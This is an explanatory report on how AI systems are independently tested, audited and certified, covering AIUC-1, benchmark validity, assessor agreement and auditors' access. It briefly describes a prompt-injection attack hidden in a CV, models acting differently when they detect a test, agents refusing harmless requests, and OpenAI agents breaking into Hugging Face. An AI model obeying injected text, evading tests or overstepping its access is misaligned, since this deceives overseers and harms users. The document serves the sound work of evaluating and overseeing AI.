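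The foundation gives two reasons for testing whole applications. The first is context, because an invented fact that would be tolerable in an internal helpdesk could be dangerous in a hospital. The second is complexity. Suppose the vendor of the ranking software adds a feature that writes a paragraph about each applicant. One program extracts the text of the CV, another finds the job's requirements, and a language model writes the paragraph. If each step works 98% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole feature works only about 94% of the time. Testing only the language model would reveal about a third of the failures.

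Choosing the measures proved difficult. Risks depended on the industry, the use, the culture, the language and the organisation, and TechNode Global reported that narrowing them down to specific tests was a challenge. The pilot's organisers recommended involving experts in the subject throughout an application's life. They also found human experts essential at every stage of testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, Singapore's Economic Development Board. (That was in May 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so testers may need less help now.)

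For the paragraph-writing feature, a tester might start by asking recruiters which mistakes would change their decisions. They might worry most about an invented qualification, a relevant job that the paragraph leaves out, or a less flattering description of a woman than of a man with the same career. Each worry suggests its own measure:

- For inventions, the tester could count how many paragraphs contain a claim that isn't in the CV.
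- For omissions, recruiters could mark the important facts in a sample of CVs, and the tester could count how many of them appear in the paragraphs.
- For bias, the tester could submit each CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and ask recruiters who can't see the names to rate the two paragraphs.

A hospital testing a similar feature for medical records might care much more about omissions, because a doctor could miss a drug allergy. It would need doctors to mark the important facts and could not use recruiters' ratings.

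This approach fits each application much better than a single formula could, but it has drawbacks. The pilot involved more than 100 people and "hundreds of hours" of work, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. If every application has its own measures, a buyer can't easily compare two products. A company that helps choose the measures could also steer the tester away from its product's weaknesses, although companies that volunteer for a pilot probably have less reason to do so than companies that need a certificate.

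The foundation published 17 case studies on 29 May 2025. Its stated aims were to inform future standards, encourage a market for outside testing and improve testing software, not to certify the applications. Companies that volunteer for outside testing are also unlikely to be typical, so the case studies are better evidence about how to test generative AI than about how reliable it is.

A voluntary starter kit for testing followed, and in July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes the programme as still matching companies with testers in May 2026. There don't seem to be any published results yet, so it is hard to say whether testers are converging on common measures.

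### AIUC-1 and the certification of agents

An AI agent takes actions as well as producing text. If the vendor turned its ranking software into an agent, it might read applications, email the applicants and book interviews without a recruiter approving each step. An applicant could then hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to rank them first. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

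AIUC-1 is a security, safety and reliability standard for such agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up whose founders came from the AI developer Anthropic, developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, an American research organisation. A consortium of companies' security chiefs helps to shape the standard. The consortium had more than 60 members in February 2026, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, and more than 250 by August.

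The AIUC-1 standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, describes a four-step process that typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first reviews the company's policies and safeguards for gaps, then works with the company to fix them. Next, it tests the agent for invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe actions and harmful output. The last step is an audit of the evidence against the standard.

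AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects and reports on the evidence. AIUC therefore helps its clients to meet the standard and then decides whether they have met it, which the rules for accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid. (AIUC also insures agents, which may give it a reason to test them carefully.)

AIUC-1 is stricter than the other schemes about how often it requires assessment. AIUC tests certified agents again every quarter, whereas a New York bias audit is valid for a year and an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier may visit only once a year. More frequent tests are an advantage because a test result applies only to the version tested, but a vendor that updates its agent every week will still make about a dozen changes between tests.

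AIUC-1 is spreading quickly. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added it to STAR, its registry of providers. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint offering in October, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' report on a company's controls.

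The combination makes sense because each part covers something the other may miss. An accountant preparing a SOC 2 report on the vendor might check who can get into the database of applicants. That wouldn't show whether the agent could be tricked into emailing one applicant's details to another, which AIUC tests for. If both parts are done well, an employer learns more about the vendor's security than it would from either alone. But it still may not learn whether the agent ranks applicants well, because an agent could resist every attack, leak nothing and invent nothing, and still rank them badly.

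### What 900 tests can show

KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to get an AIUC-1 certificate, for an agent called aIQ Capture. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injections and attempts to make it invent facts. The announcement doesn't include the number of failures. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent passed all 900 tests.

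This doesn't show that the agent never fails. If it fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all 900 is (1 − *p*)<sup>900</sup>. A higher failure rate makes a perfect run less likely. The rate at which that chance falls to 5% is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/900</sup> ≈ 0.0033

At 95% confidence, the tests rule out failure rates above about 0.33%, a limit that is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3,300 failures per million uses. That might be fine for a tool that drafts internal memos, but for an agent that handles a million job applications a year, it could mean 3,300 applicants whose details went to the wrong person or whose interviews the agent never booked.

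The bound also depends on the tests being different. If a tester wrote 30 slightly reworded versions of each of 30 attacks, and the agent always responded the same way to every version of an attack, the 900 tests would provide only as much evidence as 30, and the bound would be about 10%. Similarly, if only 150 of the tests involved prompt injection, 150 passes would give an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate for prompt injection, regardless of the results of the other 750.

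More importantly, the bound applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use. AIUC's tests are meant to be hard, so an agent might fail less often with ordinary applicants than in the tests. But attackers can keep trying. If an agent failed on 0.33% of attempts, an attacker who made 1,000 different attempts would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

Four quarterly rounds of 900 new tests without a failure would lower the bound on the agent's failure rate to about 0.08%, provided the vendor hadn't changed the agent in the meantime. But the bound would no longer hold if a company could repeat a round until the agent got a perfect score, and publish only that round. An agent with a failure rate of 0.33% has a 5% chance of a perfect score in one round, but about a 14% chance of at least one in three rounds. A buyer should therefore ask how many rounds the agent went through,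 as well as how many tests it passed.

Some uses need much lower failure rates than 900 tests could demonstrate. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, AIUC would need about 300,000 different tests without a failure. A vendor whose agent handled a million applications a year would log that many real cases in less than four months, but somebody would have to check them for failures.

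## Whether the criteria measure what they claim to

Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of how often a system fails, but that doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. For example, an acceptable impact ratio doesn't show that software for ranking job applicants picks good employees.

This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Fairness, safety and being a good employee can't be observed directly either.

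Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement, and they borrow a method from political science. An assessor first narrows a broad idea, such as a good employee, to an explicit definition, such as somebody who stays for a year and whose manager would hire them again. The assessor then builds an instrument that fits the definition, perhaps staff records and a short survey of managers, and uses it to collect figures. They think AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. Writing down the definition lets people who can't read code challenge it. An applicant could object, for example, that this definition penalises people who leave to look after a parent.

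An assessor can check a criterion by looking at what the test covers, whether two assessors get the same result, whether systems that pass do better in use, and how easily someone can raise the score without improving the system.

### What the test covers

To check a test's content, an assessor lists the parts of the quality the test is meant to measure, with help from experts and people the system affects, and compares the list with the test. The test may omit some of those parts or include something that doesn't belong.

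Suppose a vendor says its software for ranking job applicants is 90% accurate because it agrees with recruiters' past decisions 90% of the time. That figure measures how closely the software reproduces the recruiters' habits, including any prejudices they had. It doesn't measure what managers would probably want from a new hire, which is doing the job well, getting on with colleagues and staying for a while.

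Safety tests can count failures that aren't dangerous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) describes how a group of government AI institutes tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. On some tasks, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get its tools to work. Those are faults, but they don't involve leaking information or helping with fraud, so the pass rate doesn't show how often the agents did something dangerous.

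Researchers can also use statistics to check what a test measures. Two tests of bias should rank AI models in a similar order, and that order should differ from the ranking on a test of reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 tests ranked 53 models. Tests of reasoning or knowledge mostly agreed with each other. Tests of bias, or of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all with other tests meant to measure the same thing.

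BBQ, a widely used bias test, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model, so a company could improve its published score by making the model better at reasoning without making it less prejudiced.

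Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or answers graded by another AI model, predicted that two tests would rank models similarly better than sharing a subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that a safety test is bad, because safety may consist of several unrelated things. Weak agreement is still a problem for a buyer comparing two products that have both passed a "bias test", since the tests may have little in common.

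### A review of 445 benchmarks

In AI research, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of how researchers design benchmarks for language models. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts read the rest and kept 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

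About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a definition most experts would accept. Just over half (53%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. If two products score 82% and 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, the gap is less than one standard error, so a buyer has little reason to prefer the first.

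Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which apply to the ranking software as well as to language models:

- Define the quality. "Good employee" needs a definition before anyone can test for it.
- Measure only that quality. If the software misreads an unusual file format, the assessor should record that separately from bad judgment about applicants.
- Use a representative set of tasks. CVs that happen to be easy to obtain may come from one industry or one country.
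- Acknowledge the limits of reused data. Applications from 2019 may be a poor guide to applications that people now write with AI.
- Prepare for test material to leak, for instance by keeping some of it private.
- Use statistics to compare systems.
- Study the errors. If most of the good applicants whom the software rejects have had career breaks, the average score won't show it.
- Justify the claim that the test is valid, including how the result relates to real use.

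The review covers academic papers, so it leaves out the private tests that assessment firms write for their clients and many benchmarks that AI companies publish. These could be better or worse than the ones it covers. Academic authors at least have to describe their methods to reviewers, while a firm with a proprietary test may not have to describe its methods to anyone.

### Whether two assessors agree

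If two competent assessors examine the same system against the same criteria and reach different results, at least one result is wrong or the criteria are too vague. Comparing the results of assessors who worked separately can reveal such differences.

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two assessors each read the same 100 paragraphs that the vendor's software wrote about applicants. Each of them passes 90 and fails 10, and they agree on 88. If they had handed out those passes and fails at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

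κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these assessors agree much less than 88% suggests. Experts often score well below 1. When pairs of Bean's reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they averaged 0.52 on a similar statistic.

Governance assessments have the same difficulty. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small trial in which two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. They disagreed most when documents described a control but there was no separate evidence that anyone enforced it. If the ranking vendor's policy says that engineers test every release, one assessor may give credit for the policy while another wants to see the test records. A difference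 of one level decides the result if the pass mark lies between the two scores.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one model, Llama 3.1 405B. On school maths problems, Singapore initially got 89.9% and the American institute 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answer differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

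On a reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. It scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, which had spent extra time improving its instructions. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States. The maths gap came from technical differences that the institutes could remove, but the reading gap came from a choice about how much help to give the model, and the right choice depends on how much help it will get in use. Competing commercial assessors would also have less reason than these institutes to show each other their code.

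Even analysts given the same data can reach different conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same records to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Assessors given an open-ended request to check hiring software for bias could disagree in the same way.

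Assessors increasingly use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. In the network's test of agents, two AI judges disagreed with human assessors in roughly 23% and 28% of cases about whether an agent had passed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages, the AI judges were more lenient. The human assessors could see the AI judges' verdicts, so these figures may understate the disagreement. Better models may have narrowed the gap since then. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three newer AI judges scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on a different measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect.

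But agreement between AI judges can also mislead, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A report that nine judges unanimously approved the ranking software would be much weaker evidence than it sounds.

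High agreement between auditors doesn't make a test valid either. Two auditors who apply New York City's formula to the same data should get the same impact ratio, but that ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees.

### Whether passing systems do better in use

To check whether a system's test results are predictive, an assessor records them and later compares them with what happens. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues for judging rankings of AI agents this way, by how well a ranking on known cases predicts performance on new ones.

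To test the ranking software, the employer could ask managers to rate new employees after a year, without telling them how the software had ranked each person. It would also have to hire some applicants without regard to the ranking, because otherwise it would never find out how the people it rejected would have done. Suppose it hires 100 top-ranked applicants and 100 at random from everyone with the basic qualifications, and managers rate 70 of the first group and 60 of the second as good. The gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 people in each group, the same percentages would be about three standard errors apart. Few employers could run a trial that big, so the vendor would probably have to combine results from several clients hiring for similar jobs.

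Researchers can run a cheaper version of this check with language models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether four popular common-sense benchmarks predicted how well 23 models did on eight other tasks that need common sense. Because a large, capable model tends to do well at everything, the study accounted for each model's size and its scores on unrelated tests. It then checked whether the benchmarks helped to predict results for a family of models left out of the calculation. They consistently helped for only a few of the tasks, such as working out that somebody holds a false belief, and were little use for recognising sarcasm.

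Researchers, including Gevers, had already revised these four benchmarks to remove or reword bad questions. Gevers and Daelemans found that the revised versions predicted no better than the originals, so fixing a test's questions evidently doesn't always make it more useful. Some of the eight tasks had very few questions, and because all of them were tests, the study can't show how the models would do in a real job.

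*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented cases in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful in practice. Failures may be written up more often than successes, so the cases don't show how common this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. A good score doesn't rule out errors, so this is consistent with the benchmark results. Buyers need to know whether models with better scores make fewer errors in use, but benchmark designers rarely check this.

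### How easily somebody can raise the score

An assessor can check whether a criterion resists gaming by trying to improve the result without improving the system. This is easy with an impact ratio. If the software selects 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, the vendor can reach the four-fifths threshold by selecting four more women at random. Those four may be no better suited to the job than the women still rejected, and the software's assessments are no more accurate than before.

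A vendor may be able to get a better fairness score without changing the software. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) evaluated the same models in 28 ways, varying choices such as how to group people, and found that a single model's fairness score varied widely. The paper calls picking a flattering method "fairness hacking". An assessor can look for it by recalculating the result under several reasonable methods, and can prevent much of it by committing to a method before seeing the data.

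Models can also take unintended shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to hard science questions by methods that don't demonstrate the reasoning the questions are meant to test. Assessors can read the working as well as the answer, but faulty questions can mislead them. Experts found that about 3% of the questions they sampled were faulty, and in two cases a model's working looked suspicious only because the question had no solution.

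The usual defence is to test the system on new cases of the same kind and difficulty. If the ranking software scores 95% on cases the vendor has seen and 75% on new ones, the lower score is the better guide to its performance.

### Leaked questions, prompts and software

People have gamed tests for as long as there have been tests, but some features of AI make all four checks harder.

Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. The training data may therefore include test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and can answer 70% of the others will score 79%, and nobody can tell from that score that it answers only 70% of unfamiliar questions correctly. Bean and colleagues point out that contamination can happen even when developers act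 in good faith. They note that models did significantly worse on new problems of the same type as those in GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that the three institutes used. Private tests can leak too. If an assessor sends the same 2,000 applications to the vendor's server every year, the vendor may end up training its next model on them.

Results also depend on the instructions a model receives and the software around it, as the institutes' reading scores showed. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) adds that generative AI can produce different outputs from the same input, and that it is hard to say what a test should cover because developers often design these systems for open-ended use.

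The numerical precision at which a model runs can change the result of an audit, and companies often choose lower precision because it is faster and cheaper. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, repeated fairness audits at different precisions while keeping the model, records and threshold the same. In most cases the verdict held, and no verdict under the four-fifths rule changed. But one language model selected 45% of people at full precision and 54% in a lower-precision configuration. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which turned a fail into a pass because the limit was five. This doesn't show that the lower-precision version was fairer, because it failed again on selection rates when the researchers made it select as many people as the original. They recommend that auditors list the acceptable configurations in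 advance and report the range of results.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. UK AISI recommends realistic tasks and tools, partly so that models are less likely to detect that they are in a simulation.

### Certify now or wait

Given these problems, some people think certification is premature. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered a scheme to certify the processes that assessors use, such as bias audits, and concluded that the market wasn't mature enough. Good practice is still emerging, so certificates could give a false impression of agreement and make assessors slower to change their methods. The argument also seems to apply to certifying AI products, which the government did not consider. If experts disagree about how to check for fairness, a certificate saying that software is fair could mislead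 people in the same way.

A poor test may also become permanent or distract from more serious harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the harms that affect people most. It gives the example of New York City's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

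Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would rather start now. They want outside auditors to examine the leading AI developers at the level of today's best practice and then become more demanding. One of the benefits they expect is that people could use real-world outcomes to improve the standards. They take validity seriously. Auditors would choose their own measures, protect them against gaming, and attach conditions to each conclusion so that it lapses when the conditions no longer hold. (Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more audits.)

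The three institutes' experience supports starting early, because they found the faults in their maths test by using it and comparing results, and probably wouldn't have found them by waiting for a perfect test. But the revised common-sense benchmarks show that years of use and careful repair may not make a test any better at prediction. Use improves criteria only if somebody finds out what happened to the systems that passed and failed, and changes the criteria accordingly. Wallach and colleagues answer the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" by saying that this is no longer enough as companies put AI into more real settings.

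A reasonable compromise would be to certify narrow claims now, such as that an agent resisted a specified set of attacks on a certain date, and to withhold certificates for broad qualities such as safety or fairness. This works only if buyers don't read more into a certificate than it covers, and they often do.

Matching incident data to earlier assessment results could show who is right. A regulator or an insurer would need a register of assessed systems, including ones that failed but went into use anyway. For each system, it would record the version, the result on every criterion, how much people used it, and what went wrong. Usage matters because a safer system can still have more incidents if more people use it. Somebody who didn't know the assessment results should classify the incidents. Whoever runs the register would also need to look for unreported problems, since a certified company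 with a good complaints channel might report more incidents because it notices more.

If systems that passed had clearly fewer incidents than similar systems that failed, the criteria would already be useful. If they didn't, but each revision of the criteria predicted incidents better than the last, that would support starting with imperfect criteria and improving them. If several revisions made no difference, the sceptics would be right, and buyers would have relied on certificates that were little help in judging the risk.

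The register would have to be large if it covered only serious incidents. If 2% of systems that failed assessment and 1% of those that passed had one each year, researchers would need about 2,300 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If counting smaller faults as well raised the rates to 20% and 10%, they would need only about 200 in each group. Smaller faults would be a good substitute only if systems with more of them also tended to have serious incidents more often, which researchers could check as the register grew.

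## What assessors are allowed to see and how sure they can be

Even with good criteria, an assessor needs to see enough to tell whether a system meets them. When an assessor reports no serious problems, the value of the report depends on how likely they were to find a serious problem if there was one.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ranking software has a serious fault. An assessor who can only submit applications and look at the rankings would spot the fault 30% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the software has the fault falls only to about 15%:

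(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

An assessor who can read the vendor's records and question its engineers might spot a serious fault 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the system has such a fault falls to about 2%. An assessor without that access could also truthfully write, "We found no serious faults."

### Five kinds of access

The claims an assessor can support depend on the kind of access they have. AI researchers often describe access to a model as if the model were a box. With black-box access, an assessor can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access falls between the two. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers things such as training data, logs and company documents.

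Through a public interface, an assessor can submit the same 2,000 CVs with men's and women's names and show that changing the name rarely changes the ranking. Tests through the interface give much weaker evidence about what a model cannot do. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, it may lack the knowledge, or a safeguard may be blocking the answer. To find out which, assessors need a version without the safeguards.

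Access to a model's internals can help assessors test claims about why it behaves a certain way. In a model that ranks job applicants, for example, an assessor might find a pattern of activity that tracks an applicant's sex, suppress it, and see whether the rankings change. But the internals don't show how people use the rankings, such as whether recruiters read past the first ten names.

Training records can support the claim that the vendor didn't train its model on the assessor's test applications, but they can't show that the model ranks new applicants well. Two models with equally well-kept records can differ greatly in quality.

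Internal documents can show an assessor that a manager approved a release before the fairness test had finished, but a written policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it. Records of what a system did are better evidence, and they can reveal faults that no customer would see. Anthropic disclosed such a fault in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered contractor chats. Someone testing Anthropic's public products would probably have found the filters working.

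Staff interviews can support a claim about how people make decisions in practice. If four engineers separately describe the fairness sign-off as a formality, the assessor has learned something the signed forms would not show. But the engineers' opinion that the software is accurate is poor evidence that it is.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. In accounting, the terms "limited assurance" and "reasonable assurance" describe how much risk of a wrong conclusion an assessor accepts. The AALs also specify what the auditor takes on trust. The paper's cost estimates are rough, and its dates for the upper levels depended on heavy investment starting soon after January 2026.

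| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor verifies | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | How one system behaves in standard tests, and whether documents match stated policies | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The areas sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | A sample of the company's own tests, whether staff follow its policies, and whether the model examined is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
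| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All important safety claims, and all major training runs and deployments | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company's whole operation, even if it is trying hard to deceive | Possibly late 2027 |

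The levels differ most in how well they guard against dishonesty. An AAL-1 auditor can catch a company's mistakes, but probably not its lies. An AAL-2 auditor can also catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity, such as a rival government checking a treaty.

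Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers. They acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count work at this level as an audit. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The two upper levels aren't feasible yet, mainly because an auditor would have to show that the company had left nothing out. A developer could open its files on ten models and keep quiet about an eleventh. An employee could switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Accounting for the company's computing power would partly solve this. If a developer owns 100,000 chips and the auditor can confirm what 97% of them did all year, a secret training run can have used at most the other 3,000. Somebody could still train a smaller model within that limit,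 and nobody can yet do this accounting reliably at the scale of a frontier developer. Auditors would also need ways to monitor the company constantly and to check sensitive information without exposing it. Eventually, they may have to guard against deception by AI models as well as by companies.

### Outside assessment in December 2025

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessment in December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few had early or deeper access, but usually for at most a few weeks before a release, and sometimes only for days. Access to model internals, source code and training data was rare. Evaluators mostly tested what models could do, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture.

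Practical problems made this limited access worse. Companies restricted how many queries an evaluator could send, and sometimes updated a model partway through an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results. Overloaded providers could swap in a weaker model without telling anyone. Contracts were mostly confidential, and some companies didn't name their evaluators. Developers took part voluntarily, so evaluators depended on their goodwill for access.

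There were some exceptions. The American and British governments' AI institutes had tested models before release, and the paper counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. (Three of the paper's co-authors work there.)

### METR's review of a risk report

A later review by METR (2026), published in May, shows what a little extra access can add. It examined Anthropic's argument, from a February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

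METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the private material its reviewers saw, including an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had relied mainly on this survey, which asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR also drew on material from a previous review, when Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

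The lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "<50% chance" within three months, so 16 people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who thought it was zero. Five employees had at first given a different answer. After contacting them to clarify what they meant, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

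METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-ups. Interviews with the five might have shown whether it had.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Its agreement depended substantially on other evidence, including its own test results and the model's months in public use without credible reports that it had automated a risky field of research. METR saw the survey that Anthropic relied on, but the survey was weak, which illustrates the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

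METR's review looks like AAL-1 work under Brundage and colleagues' definitions, because METR relied heavily on what Anthropic chose to send and on its answers to questions. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it made no redactions, but METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details without being able to block a whole review.

### Evaluators inside the company

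Access has widened considerably in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In September, the heads of several frontier developers promised to go further and "embed" outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could help. Apollo evaluates frontier models and hopes to do this work. Evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo gives the example of July 2026,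 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test of the finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

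"Employee-like" access could mean many things, since a new engineer and a head of research may see very different files. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter with more than 100 signatories, evaluators and researchers asked for transparency about the access each evaluator receives. Readers need this information to judge how much weight to give a report that finds no problems.

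These arrangements could bring the leading developers up to AAL-2, and keeping assessors permanently inside the company is one of the simpler routes towards AAL-3. But an AAL-2 audit takes months, so work that began in October could hardly have reached that level by early December. Much of this scrutiny is still optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

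### Assurance cases

An assessor with employee-like access could spend years reading files, so they need a way to decide which evidence matters. An assurance case, or safety case when the subject is safety, is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power.

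Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that could supply some of the evidence for such a case, including close monitoring of models in internal use and sandboxes that contain models during research.

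The ranking software's vendor might claim that when a particular employer hires for its call centre, the software fails to recommend good female applicants for an interview at most five percentage points more often than good male ones. To support this, the vendor would argue that a valid test found no larger gap and that the employer uses the software the same way the assessor tested it.

| Claim | Evidence | Access needed |
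|---|---|---|
| In a test, the gap was under five points | Results for 2,000 applications that experienced recruiters had rated | Interface |
| The model had not seen the test applications | Lists of training data | Training records |
| The employer uses the version that the assessor tested | Release log, checked against the model itself | Internal documents and model internals |
| Recruiters interview the people the software recommends | Recruiters' accounts, checked against interview records | Staff interviews and internal documents |

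The main claim depends on all four smaller claims. If the assessor is 95% sure of each, and the possible mistakes are unrelated, they can be about 81% sure of the whole argument. If the vendor refuses to show its training records, and the assessor is only 50% sure that the model hadn't seen the test applications, their confidence in the whole argument falls to 43%. More testing through the interface won't fix this, because it provides evidence for other claims.

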